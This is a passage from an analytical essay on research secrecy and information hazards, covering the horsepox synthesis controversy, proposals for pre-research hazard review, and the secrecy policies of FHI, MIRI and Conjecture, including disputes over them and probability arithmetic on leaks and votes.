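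Volker Thiel, the paper's academic editor at *PLOS ONE*, agreed that the concern was valid. But in *Synthetic viruses* (2018), he denied that the paper made the return of smallpox much more likely. Inglesby, in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018), replied that the paper lowered the technical hurdles and that its claimed benefits did not justify this. They disagree about how much the paper added to existing knowledge. If Thiel is right, the harm from the methods themselves was small.

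That would still leave the publicity, which Kevin Esvelt's contribution, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), treats as the hazard, because journalists spelled out what the published methods implied and spread it widely. Noyce and Evans count this attention as the benefit, while Esvelt considers it a large part of the harm. Both can be right, since press coverage reaches government agencies and would-be attackers alike. But agencies could have learned of the danger from a private briefing, while attackers depended on public sources, so Esvelt has the stronger argument about both the methods and the headlines.

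The warning's effect does not seem to have lasted, either. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, observed that almost nobody noticed. Someone worried about attention hazards would not object to the lack of press coverage, but it counts against the idea that publication had put experts and the public on lasting alert.

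*A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) used the controversy to examine how hard it is to predict what a discovery will lead to. Gronvall also co-wrote Lewis's information-hazards paper, which lists horsepox among the signs that existing safeguards sometimes fail.

### Review before the work begins

Jonas Sandbrink, a researcher at the institute, and James Smith took up the problem again in 2022, when more scientists were sharing their data, computer code and detailed methods online. They think this openness makes most biology more reliable and improves defences against disease, but they worry that in a small subset of research, such as engineering viruses, it could help someone cause a pandemic.

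For that subset they propose storing the sensitive material in databases that only approved users can access, as British medical research already does. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds patients' records from general practices, screens applicants and reviews their plans before granting access, and many researchers who use such records share their code openly. If nobody outside can see the data, the researchers can still release simulated data or publish a checksum, a short string calculated from the data that anyone who gains access later can use to confirm that the data have not changed.

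Controlled access would have suited the botulinum sequence well, but it has problems. Scientists have complained that a US database of genetic information is needlessly difficult to use. A rule that grants access to institutions with a strong track record may also shut out good researchers elsewhere.

Controls at publication are weakening because scientists increasingly post preprints, papers that no journal has reviewed yet. In one analysis, 68% of preprint servers screened papers in some way before posting them, so an author rejected by one server can try another. Screening standards also change. The medical server medRxiv used to decline work on pathogens that could cause pandemics, but it accepted coronavirus studies during the COVID-19 pandemic because doctors and public-health officials needed the results quickly.

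Smith and Sandbrink therefore want review to happen much earlier. Many scientists already preregister their studies, recording their plans before they start, and they could have the risks assessed at the same time. The plans might need protection too, since a public description of a dangerous project could be an idea hazard. Early review would probably have caught the horsepox and bird flu projects, whose aims were clear from the start. It would have missed the botulinum toxin, which arrived in a sample from a patient, and might have missed mousepox, where the researchers were trying to do something else. Journals would therefore still face some of these decisions after the research was done.

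Progress has been slow. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, which appeared in August 2026, still recommends that governments and journals introduce review before submission, agreed criteria for removing details, and tiered access to risky data.

### What the institute did with its own work

The Future of Humanity Institute advised others to review hazards early, but the chapter on biological risk in Sandberg's final report mentions no internal review of risky papers and no paper that the institute withheld. The report is the fullest public account of the institute's history, though Sandberg describes it as his own perspective and neither unbiased nor complete. The chapter covers the team's research, its dealings with the UN's Biological Weapons Convention and with law enforcement, and its work during the COVID-19 pandemic.

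The report's "Learnings" section does not discuss secrecy either. Sandberg regrets that the institute neglected university politics, misjudged some of its messages to other parts of Oxford, and did not organise itself well as it grew. He mentions such practices only once, elsewhere in the report, where he writes that the institute's researchers helped other organisations consider their information-hazard policies and specific hazards. He does not name the organisations or describe the advice.

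The institute may have had little to keep secret. It ran no biology laboratory, so any hazards it created would mostly have been ideas, and its staff published freely on sensitive subjects, including a study of which kinds of people pose the greatest biological risk and a list of past laboratory accidents. The 2018 paper used cases that were already famous, which kept its own attention hazard small.

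Sandberg also writes that the institute gave little weight to structure and process and held very few planning meetings. Any vetting was therefore more likely to be a conversation between colleagues, which leaves no record, than a formal procedure. A public history is not the place to list papers too dangerous to publish, but Sandberg could have described any rule the institute used to decide. Outsiders cannot tell whether the institute followed its own three recommendations, or whether keeping quiet ever deprived it of a correction like the one the botulinum researchers received so late.

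## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's decision to stop publishing by default

Unlike the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a rule for handling its own hazardous ideas. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), wrote in *2018 Update* that MIRI would now keep most of its discoveries internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, and he called such research "nondisclosed-by-default". According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first organisation of its kind to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because it would provide data on what happens when an organisation does this.

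### Checks before 2018

MIRI had worried about its own results for years. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a member of its board, who recalled that the institute "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, it seems reasonable to give a 10% chance that a particular digit of pi nobody has calculated is a 7. The method treats these probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. It is far too slow for practical use, and Salamon said it involved a moderate amount of mathematics and no engineering. She said MIRI had been similarly careful with Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which she thought an even more extreme example.

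MIRI made these checks case by case, and both ideas eventually became public. Yudkowsky's ban on Roko's basilisk also concerned a single idea. A donor who reviewed AI safety charities every year knew of one more case, from 2010, in which MIRI had decided not to publish something and still had not released it. The donor wondered whether everyone had forgotten it.

By 2017 Yudkowsky was treating secrecy as a general requirement for any project trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. His *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written that year and later posted on LessWrong, grades such projects on several requirements. In an adequate project, everyone agrees to keep results private and shares information only with colleagues who need it. In a somewhat weaker one, a few researchers form a closed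 group with their leaders' approval. Their colleagues accept that worrying about dangerous ideas is neither boasting nor "a trick to get out of needing to write papers", a suspicion that Yudkowsky evidently foresaw and that MIRI was about to face.

### What the rule covered

Under the new policy, someone at MIRI had to justify publishing a result, usually by pointing to a specific benefit for safety, whereas in most of science researchers have to justify withholding one. Soares also encouraged researchers to treat writing up their work as a secondary priority, so a harmless result could stay private because nobody had written it up. Outsiders therefore could not assume that a withheld result was dangerous.

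The policy mainly covered a set of projects that MIRI had started in 2017. Engineers normally train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's millions or billions of internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. This works well but produces systems that even their makers struggle to understand. MIRI wanted to build an alternative from the ground up that would be as widely applicable but transparent enough for people to aim it reliably at a chosen goal. Its researchers also looked for ways to make parts of an AI's thinking easy to inspect, and they tested particular alignment problems in software, much of it written in the programming language Haskell.

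Soares disclosed this much but kept the technical details private. He warned that the new methods would not be used to sort pictures of cats any time soon, and guessed that most outsiders would consider the research of only academic interest.

MIRI still published some work, such as its studies of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. But by the end of 2020 the rule also covered most of its other research. MIRI (2020) warned in its annual update that its public papers did not represent its research as a whole.

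The strictest conditions applied at special retreats and in certain rooms, where everyone understood that ideas would not be shared further, except perhaps after a long and irritating process and with the active support of all participants. Each participant effectively had a veto, which would have kept many harmless ideas private, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

### Soares's five reasons

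Soares said he was describing his own thinking, not trying to prove that every rational person would choose the same policy. He reasoned that MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk and that its half-finished ideas would be of little use to anyone else. Its researchers would reach important insights sooner if they did not have to write everything up or defend their intuitions to a wide audience. They also worried that their insights might advance capabilities research, the effort to make AI more powerful, and they thought more freely when they could set that worry aside. Even when a worry turned out to be silly, he thought it was better to examine it before telling the public than before telling a colleague.

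Moving the safety check from the first conversation to the moment of publication makes sense, since researchers abandon most ideas long before anyone wants to publish them. But this requires only a delay in publishing. MIRI could have let its researchers talk privately for a year or two, then reviewed the results and published whatever seemed safe. Soares would probably have answered that researchers who expect to publish eventually will still think about how their work will look to others. He thought people badly underestimate how much effort they spend on this.

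Soares explained why nobody else needed MIRI's unfinished ideas by comparing them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could not express it in mathematics. Most scientists could ignore the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into a few equations. But the comparison also supports an argument against secrecy, because Maxwell was an outsider who, as Soares says, found the equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had shown his notes only to trusted assistants, someone else might have had to start again.

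The need to work quickly is also a reason both for and against publishing. Researchers who don't write papers have more time for research, but other people working on the same problem then lose time repeating it. Soares was not very worried about this, because few people outside MIRI cared about the questions it was studying, and those who had read its papers often misunderstood them. This was a fair description of the audience in 2018, but it also meant that MIRI already had few competent critics and would have fewer once it published less.

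### Could an insight into safety make AI more powerful?

MIRI hoped to clear up basic confusions about what goals and optimisation are. It did not expect to build a dangerous AI by accident, but Soares feared that anyone might be able to use the concepts that resulted from this work.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 lies between 2 and 3. Engineers can use this to find how large their errors could be, but it doesn't make computers any faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like interval arithmetic, it should share them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it. A discovery of that kind might help everyone build stronger AI. Soares thought it very hard to predict what a new insight would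 lead to, since the consequences might take five or ten years to appear.

The worry that MIRI's research could advance AI capabilities was reasonable, because abstract ideas have often found unexpected uses. But MIRI's own record gave it little support. Soares pointed out that practical researchers were not using logical induction or MIRI's decision theories. If years of published insights had done nothing for capabilities, the next few insights probably wouldn't either, unless the new project was going much better than the old ones. Soares believed it was, so his case for secrecy depended on his optimism about the research.

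He also conceded that the danger would be smaller if AGI was close, because a new theory would then arrive too late to affect how companies built it. Yet MIRI was in a hurry largely because AGI might be close. Soares replied that his colleagues disagreed about the timing, and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. That was a sensible precaution in 2018. Companies later built far stronger systems by scaling up neural networks trained with gradient descent, so an unfinished alternative to gradient descent would probably have made little difference to them.

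As a rough illustration, suppose the project had a 10% chance of success and half of all successes would have sped up AI capabilities. Secrecy would then have prevented harm in 5% of cases but deprived MIRI of most outside criticism in every case. This could still be worthwhile if the harm was human extinction. But if isolation lowered the chance of success from 10% to 8%, it would eliminate a fifth of the successes that secrecy was meant to make safe.

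### Thinking in closed rooms

Soares expected isolation to raise the chance of success because he believed secrecy made his colleagues more productive. Many of them, himself included, had noticed that they flinched from ideas whose implications they had not yet worked out. They reported that at closed retreats they could think more freely and their discussions ranged further. He feared that without such privacy they would avoid the area where most of the deep insights might lie. He also mentioned startup founders who had found it easier to concentrate while their company was secret, though he considered better focus a minor benefit.

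The evidence for freer thinking is thin, because it consists of researchers' reports about their own minds at events that differed from ordinary work in more than one way. MIRI offered a partial alternative explanation in its 2020 update, observing that small retreats seem to produce unusually good conversations and that much of their energy presumably comes from being new and short. A fair test would have compared closed retreats with open ones of the same length and counted correct results, since a wide-ranging discussion can still reach wrong conclusions.

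The effect is still believable. Anyone who thinks a stray remark could help end the world will be careful about what they say, and perhaps about what they think. But MIRI had itself encouraged this caution. Soares described a "conservative security mindset" under which many ideas near alignment counted as potentially useful for capabilities until somebody proved them harmless. Keeping research private eased an inhibition that MIRI's own teaching had helped create, and a less demanding standard of proof might have eased some of it with fewer drawbacks.

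### The costs MIRI predicted

Soares also listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- It would have more trouble attracting new researchers and finding out who worked well with whom.
- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without its insights.
- Visitors and outside experts would be able to give less useful feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved their support.
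- Keeping secrets would strain relationships and take time to organise.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would try to offset the damage to recruitment, and he was not very concerned about slowing other people down, but he thought MIRI would probably suffer the remaining drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting such a policy years earlier. It could accept them in 2018 because money was less scarce and it no longer saw persuading the wider field as its job.

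Few organisations publish such a candid list of objections to their own policy. But Soares described the donors' difficulty as a fundraising problem, although donors who cannot see the work are also less able to notice that it is going badly. He mentioned independent rediscovery too, but only as a waste of effort. Rediscovery would also end whatever protection the secrecy had provided, and MIRI could not control how the other discoverer published the result.

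### Jessica Taylor's account and the replies

Secrecy inside MIRI began before the announcement. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, described it in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation that Salamon led. Taylor's account is one person's memory of events four years earlier, and Soares disputes parts of it.

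Taylor writes that the institute became very secretive after its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many colleagues were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and other researchers "were told not to even ask each other" about their work, because a colleague on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people working on similar things. In a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor names Soares as the executive. She adds that MIRI kept some mathematics about extortion and binding commitments secret because it might do harm, without saying much about how.

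Taylor also wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive. She says people discouraged her, arguing that AGI would come sooner if rationalists, as members of the LessWrong community call themselves, had a real conversation about the subject. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. She says people constantly urged her to consider the harm publishing might do, but not the possible benefits or the harm of concealment.

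In reply to Taylor's first post, Soares wrote that he thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood in some of the conversations she described. He recalled that they regularly miscommunicated in her last months at MIRI. After her second post, he wrote that many of her claims seemed rooted in truth but strangely distorted. He remembered the rule about colleagues' projects differently. By his account, several researchers had wanted to do closed research, and they debated at length whether to keep private their results, subjects and even the names of participants. To get everyone back to work, he said something like "come to me if you're having trouble".

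Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She said she had complained about it and that MIRI might then have changed it, and she accepted that not everyone remembered such a rule. She also corrected her second post after Soares denied having meant that he knew how to build AGI.

The two accounts agree that researchers kept some projects secret from one another and that Soares acted as a go-between. They disagree about whether the researchers or their managers wanted this, and about whether anyone forbade questions. Taylor is the only source for the story about the forecast, and she does not say in it who discouraged her. Soares said that his reply to the second post covered only claims that named him.

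Many organisations with secrets to protect limit what even trusted staff know, because each extra person who knows a secret might let it slip. It also makes sense to set up such rules early, since many colleagues may have heard about a discovery by the time the team realises it is dangerous.

The arrangement is hard on a small research group, though. Ten researchers can form 45 pairs, and if they cannot ask one another what they are working on, a single manager has to notice every useful connection among them. Soares's closed rooms may have encouraged free discussion among the people inside, but a rule against asking questions would have discouraged it everywhere else. MIRI's list of drawbacks covered this problem, if at all, only under logistics.

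### "Largely failed"

Soares wrote in 2018 that none of his colleagues expected the new research to fail soon. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointment at the concrete results. In December 2020 Soares announced that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year on all its activities, including moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

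Soares did not know why the project had failed. The team might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the underlying theory might have been wrong. Part of the reason for giving up was that he felt the work was moving too slowly to be ready before AGI. Two years earlier he had predicted that secrecy would significantly speed up research on net. The outcome doesn't support that prediction, though it doesn't refute it either, since an open project might have been even slower.

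How much secrecy mattered depends on why the research failed. If the theory was flawed, an outside mathematician might have found the flaw early, and if the software was the problem, experienced engineers might have improved it. If the research problem was simply too hard, publishing would have changed little. Soares had seen all the work and couldn't tell which explanation was right, so people who have seen almost none of it can't either.

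Outsiders also cannot tell whether the silence protected anyone. A failed attempt to build safer AI could still contain a technique that makes AI more powerful, in which case MIRI was right to keep it private, or it could contain nothing anyone would want to use. The botulinum dispute ended because other laboratories finally obtained the bacterium and tested it, but MIRI's announcement included no code or theory that outsiders could test in the same way.

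MIRI does deserve credit for how the project ended. Its leaders gave up their favourite idea after about three years and announced the failure bluntly, although people often accuse closed groups of clinging to bad ideas. It seems to have helped that some researchers had spent the pandemic living and working together in quiet rural places. MIRI reported that they had been getting feedback faster, running more decisive experiments and changing course more often, and that abandoning the 2017 projects was the biggest such change. Close criticism among colleagues can evidently serve some of the purposes of outside review. The improvement also suggests that such criticism had been too slow during the project's first few years.

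Parts of the hidden work may have become public since. While working mainly on the new research, Soares had stumbled on a solution to an older MIRI problem about how an AI could trust the successors it builds. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". In 2020 MIRI said it might carry some theories and insights from the failed project into later plans in a different form. A reader could not easily tell whether an idea in a later paper came from that project. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions* came out, but it describes how to run an AI project and reveals nothing about this one.

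### Paying for research that outsiders could not read

A month after the announcement, the reviewer of AI safety charities who knew of the 2010 case described the dilemma that secrecy created for MIRI's donors. If they supported any group that claimed to have important secrets, they would attract charlatans, but if they refused, they would push honest groups to reveal dangerous ideas in exchange for money. A silent institute may have little to show, and the reviewer noted that its staff may also simply enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets.

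The reviewer's best suggestion was that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones, but the reviewer had not heard of MIRI arranging this. A MIRI-funded researcher thought the problem was smaller, arguing that donors could judge any organisation by its public output and treat the rest like administrative overhead. This rule is practical for donors, but it gives no value to the hidden research, which MIRI considered its most important work.

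Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest donor in 2020, had struggled to judge its research even when the institute published freely. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) says that it gave $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations, partly because it had difficulty evaluating the technical quality of the work. In 2017 it awarded $3.75 million over three years. It added further support in 2019, after the new policy, and recommended another $7,703,750 in 2020. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists $6,243,750 of this as awarded in February 2020, ten months before Soares announced the failure.

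A committee set the size of Open Philanthropy's 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI by combining its members' separate judgements. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI much as before, and its page on the 2020 grant does not mention undisclosed research. Combining judgements can't supply information that no member has, so unless some members had seen the undisclosed work, they must have relied on MIRI's earlier papers and their opinions of its staff.

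Soares's fear about fundraising therefore did not come true with MIRI's largest donor. Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million that MIRI had received in 2020 by the time of its December update. An institute with one large, patient donor can keep its work secret and stay funded, but one that depends on thousands of small donors probably cannot, because few of them know the staff well enough to take the work on trust.

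Taylor objected to asking for this kind of trust. In *Occupational Infohazards* she argued that MIRI withheld the information donors and employees needed to assess its claims, on the grounds that it was dangerous, and then also withheld what they needed to assess the danger. She pointed out that people can sometimes prove they have a secret without revealing it. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians, for example, challenged each other to public contests, and one who had a secret method for solving a type of equation could show that he had it by winning.

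A contest of this kind needs a task on which the hidden method outperforms known methods. MIRI had no such task, since Soares admitted that its progress showed up mostly in abstract arguments and only weakly in working demonstrations. A confidential review by a few independent experts would have suited MIRI better. The policy allowed something similar, as MIRI could share particular findings with other closed research groups, but experts chosen because they shared MIRI's outlook would have been less likely to challenge it.

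### The turn to public warnings

In 2018 Soares said that MIRI was "simply and only" trying to make research progress and was leaving public persuasion to others. In 2021 a commenter under Soares's reply to Taylor argued that MIRI was not an advocacy group, on the grounds that it had said almost nothing for four years.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and communications over research because its leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

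A book can warn of superintelligence without revealing technical insights, so the campaign never required MIRI to give up its reasons for keeping them private. The change in attitude is clearest when compared with Taylor's story of the discouraged forecast. If she remembers correctly, people around MIRI in 2017 feared that even talking about when AGI might arrive would bring it closer. By 2023 several companies were openly racing to build AGI, so another warning was unlikely to give them the idea, but it could still teach governments and voters a lot.

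The new strategy also gave donors something to judge, because anyone can read a book and see how the public responds. It helped them less in judging MIRI's future projects. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI representative regretted being unable to offer comparisons that would help outsiders evaluate those projects. MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before, and the representative could offer only the book as some evidence that it could succeed at something new.

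## Conjecture's written secrecy policy of 2022

Conjecture, a London AI alignment company, published the secrecy rules that its staff, interns and collaborators had to follow. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) reproduces the internal document, omitting only the details of computer security. MIRI explained why it kept its research private, but outsiders know its day-to-day rules mainly from people who worked there.

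Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, which started work in March 2022 with five employees. Leahy had helped lead EleutherAI, an online community that builds AI models and gives them away, and he had found hazardous ideas tricky to handle in such an open group. Conjecture would keep its research and models private by default, as MIRI did, but for a more practical reason. Its researchers experimented directly on large language models, and Leahy thought they would almost certainly stumble on ways to make AI more powerful, because a model that does what people want is also more useful.

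Conjecture published the rules partly so that outsiders could shame it for breaking them. It also hoped other organisations would adopt similar rules, since two groups can talk more freely when each knows what the other may repeat. It admitted that this trust depended mostly on people's fear of ruining their reputation in a small field by leaking a secret.

### What counted as hazardous

The policy covered only information that could speed up the development of AGI, not facts that might embarrass the company. This limit was valuable because an organisation that can call any awkward fact hazardous can hide its own misconduct. However, outsiders still had no way to check how Conjecture used the label.

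Conjecture gave five examples of information to keep secret. Three were code, techniques and theories that would let people train neural networks faster. The other two were Conjecture's use of a publicly described technique and its mere interest in one. These last two are attention hazards, because a laboratory's interest suggests to others that a neglected paper is worth trying.

Conjecture required staff to make any new project secret if it could "conceivably" lead to more powerful AI, which almost any research on language models could. But its advice on particular situations let staff discuss an idea freely if it helped alignment and was very unlikely to advance capabilities. One reader complained that the document explained the procedure but not how to decide whether an idea was hazardous. Conjecture had promised to write better guidelines after a few months' trial. Another version on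 the company's website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), contains neither the promise nor the guidelines.

### Three levels of disclosure

Conjecture classified every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, while members of a particular group, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation, could know about a private one. Conjecture discouraged the private level because its boundaries were vague. It also preferred to hide whole projects, even though this would hide some harmless details, because a few large secrets are easier to keep track of than a hundred small ones.

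Each secret project had an access document listing everyone who knew about the project and any facts they could share more widely. To add a colleague, a member spoke to the project leader and then gave everyone on the list a chance to object. An "infohazard coordinator", who was on every list, settled disagreements. Members normally shared secrets orally because written messages leave copies. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, as posted on LessWrong, also warns that online documents keep their old versions, so a deleted secret may still be readable.

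The basic rule inside the company was "need to know". Ideally, people would not know how many secret projects their colleagues had. Staff could say that they were working on something secret, which is more than Jessica Taylor remembered MIRI allowing. If asked directly, they had to admit that a policy prevented them from answering and explain why. But Conjecture also advised them to steer conversations towards other work, so this openness mostly helped people who already suspected enough to ask.

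Conjecture's policy covered some awkward situations. Under the policy, if a stranger at a conference mentions a brilliant idea related to your secret project, you may ask how far they have got, but you can't reveal anything in return, even if the exchange would be useful and you may never meet again. If you hear someone discussing a hazardous idea in public, you should warn them only if you are confident you can do so without giving away more.

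Conjecture would fire anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including its own leaders. It treated accidental leaks more leniently and urged people to report them quickly. This was sensible, because staff who fear being fired for an accidental leak will hide it, and the company loses its chance to limit the damage.

Conjecture also acknowledged that secrecy would be hard on its staff. Most were immigrants, many were young, and they socialised largely with colleagues, often by talking about their projects. Lonely or frightened people are more likely to confide in someone. Conjecture therefore considered giving everyone some work they could discuss, and adding to each secret project a trusted friend who would know its general purpose but not the technical details. It guaranteed neither measure and wrote that it would prefer not to employ people who had trouble keeping secrets.

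### The arithmetic of leaks and vetoes

Conjecture justified keeping secrets from its own staff with the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse, applied to indiscreet employees instead of overoptimistic publishers. If each employee has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, a company of 30 has a 74% chance of avoiding a leak. That chance falls to 21% if each employee's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. Conjecture concluded that anything it told the whole company would leak. Hiring had made the problem much worse, since a company of eight, Conjecture's original size, would have a 66% chance of avoiding a leak if each employee's chance were 95%.

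Short access lists help by limiting what each leak exposes. If five people know a secret and each is 95% reliable, it stays safe with probability 77%. If 30 such people work in six teams of five, each with its own secret, the chance that nobody leaks anything is 21%, the same as if all 30 knew every secret. But each leak exposes one project instead of six, unless it comes from the coordinator, who knows them all.

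Conjecture's policy made it difficult to release anything because so many people had to agree. A secret project could become private only if all its members and the coordinator agreed. Making a private project public required approval from all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. In an invented example, a project has five members, who each independently approve a harmless result with probability 0.9. All five approve it with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%, so 41% of harmless results stay hidden before anyone else has voted. If the project is secret and the coordinator is as cautious as the members, the share that becomes private falls to 53%.

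Requiring unanimity does keep more dangerous results private. Suppose each member would mistakenly approve a harmful result with probability 0.3. With independent votes, the options compare as follows:

| Votes needed | Harmless results that get out | Harmful results that get out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

Requiring five votes instead of four stops about three more harmful results in every hundred but also hides 33 more harmless ones. If the two kinds were equally common, the stricter rule would be worthwhile only if releasing a harmful result did at least twelve times as much damage as hiding a harmless one. If harmless results were ten times as common, the ratio would have to be about 116. Someone who thinks a leak could hasten human extinction might accept even that ratio. But Conjecture thought that some leaks would do little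 damage and that nobody could usually tell in advance which ones.

Real colleagues also talk before they vote, and the majority will often persuade a lone doubter, so requiring unanimity keeps fewer results secret, both harmless and harmful, than the table suggests. A commenter on LessWrong also noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. By Conjecture's own reasoning, the secrets that the most people know are also the most likely to have leaked already, so continuing to hide them achieves the least.

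### One person who knew everything

Leahy was chief executive and coordinator. He could keep someone off a project even if all its members wanted to add them, though Conjecture expected him to do so only if he had private information about that person. He also decided whether a leak was deliberate, and therefore whether the person responsible kept their job. He had to show his reasoning to everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would decide.

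Leahy's power was mostly to keep things secret. He could not release a secret alone, and he had to give a strong reason to refuse anyone's request to make a project secret, but the rules did not require him to give a reason for keeping a project secret.

It makes sense for somebody to know about every project, since otherwise two teams might unknowingly do the same work. But two anonymous critics argued in June 2023 that the arrangement gave Leahy even more power than most chief executives have, because only he could see everything the company was doing. Staff who knew only their own projects could not tell whether Conjecture as a whole was making AI more dangerous. A commenter from Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, thought the arrangement would also hurt Leahy, who would have nobody to talk to about the company's whole strategy. They suggested that two people should know every secret. This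 would be an easy improvement, especially if the second person did not report to the first.

Outside reviewers were supposed to provide a further check. Conjecture suggested the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, but none had yet agreed. The Lightcone commenter expected the reviewers to take months over decisions that should take days, and proposed asking them to promise an answer within a month.

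Even prompt reviewers could have protected only against the unilateralist's curse, by stopping Conjecture from publishing something dangerous. They offered no protection against unnecessary secrecy, because the company did not have to consult them about results it wanted to hide. All four had also commented on the policy before its publication and worked in the same small field, so they might have shared some of Conjecture's blind spots.

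The version of the policy on Conjecture's website still requires outside approval but names no reviewers. It refers readers to a list of "Trusted Sources" that is no longer there.

### Millidge's criticism

In August 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an essay arguing that people in AI safety call far too many ideas hazardous. He wrote that he was describing failures he had seen himself, but did not say where. A commenter on *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a LessWrong post about the essay, recalled that Millidge had been working at Conjecture. The company is therefore probably one source of his complaints, though it is unclear which of them apply to it.

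Millidge accepts that some ideas are dangerous, and thinks that someone who finds a way to train networks 100 times faster should generally keep it secret. He objects to secrecy mainly because it removes feedback. A researcher who calls an idea hazardous appears both brilliant and responsible, and loses nothing if the idea is worthless, because nobody can check whether it works.

He had often heard people call an idea extremely hazardous, then learned when they described it that someone had published it years earlier, with mixed results. They had not searched the literature properly because they saw little point in researching an idea they did not intend to use. Even a careful search can miss earlier work, since academics rarely publish their failures. Several doctoral students may have tried and abandoned an idea that looks unexplored.

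Conjecture's rules did little to prevent this. Anyone could ask to make a project secret, and the coordinator would normally agree. Before deciding, he and the project leader discussed where information about the project already existed, but the examples they were given were notes, code and forum posts, not scientific papers. Conjecture did suggest starting a secret project to find out how dangerous an idea was, and publishing the idea if it proved safe. That would answer Millidge's objection if people did it regularly. But Conjecture planned to use its quarterly reviews to check whether access lists were up to date, not whether each project still needed to be secret.

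When a LessWrong user asked for examples of such rediscovered ideas, another replied that some people at Conjecture had thought of chain-of-thought prompting and kept it secret shortly before other researchers published it. The method asks a language model to reason step by step before it answers. The commenter admitted to having no inside knowledge. The best-known paper on the method came out in January 2022, six months before Conjecture published its policy, so the story can't be evidence about how the written rules worked. If the story is true, it also differs from Millidge's examples because the idea was very good, and the secrecy failed because the idea was also easy to find. The same commenter called it obvious to any schoolteacher.

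### Whether a small group can solve alignment

Millidge also thinks strict secrecy wrongly assumes that science advances through a lone genius who solves the whole problem. Most fields advance because many people build on each other's work. If the leading machine-learning researchers of 2012 had kept every later advance among themselves, most of the people who produced those advances would never have entered the field. He doubts a panel of trusted insiders could make up for this, since it would soon have more requests than it could handle and would leave out unknown newcomers, such as Einstein when he made his early discoveries as a patent clerk.

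One LessWrong commenter answered with the example of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s when apparently nobody else was close to his main results. Another thought wartime work on encrypted messages would soon have led someone else to the same results. The first commenter contrasted Shannon's work with the transistor, which several laboratories were racing to invent. Hiding an idea like Shannon's might delay it by many years, but hiding the transistor would have gained very little time. Conjecture's own examples are more like the transistor, because they were faster ways to train networks, which many people at much larger companies were looking for.

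Other commenters argued that solving alignment is more like completing one engineering project, which small groups often manage, than developing a whole science. The comparison is less convincing because no one knows what the finished product should look like. Engineers can test a compiler by running it, but alignment researchers often disagree about whether they have made any progress.

A stronger reply to Millidge is that an insight useful to both alignment and capabilities researchers may do harm if the capabilities researchers use it faster. The aim is to learn how to control powerful AI before somebody builds it. One commenter estimated that 10 to 100 times as many people work on capabilities as on alignment, and suggested asking whether hiding an idea would delay capabilities by more months than the secrecy procedures would delay alignment.

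Millidge's view of science can also support secrecy. If progress depends on large numbers of people, a small group can't do much with an idea it hides, while the whole field could. This applies to both dangerous ideas and alignment ideas. The argument therefore supports hiding a trick that only makes training faster, but publishing a method that mainly makes AI easier to control. Many of Conjecture's ideas probably fell between the two, since Leahy expected better alignment to make models more useful.

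### Trust, status and power

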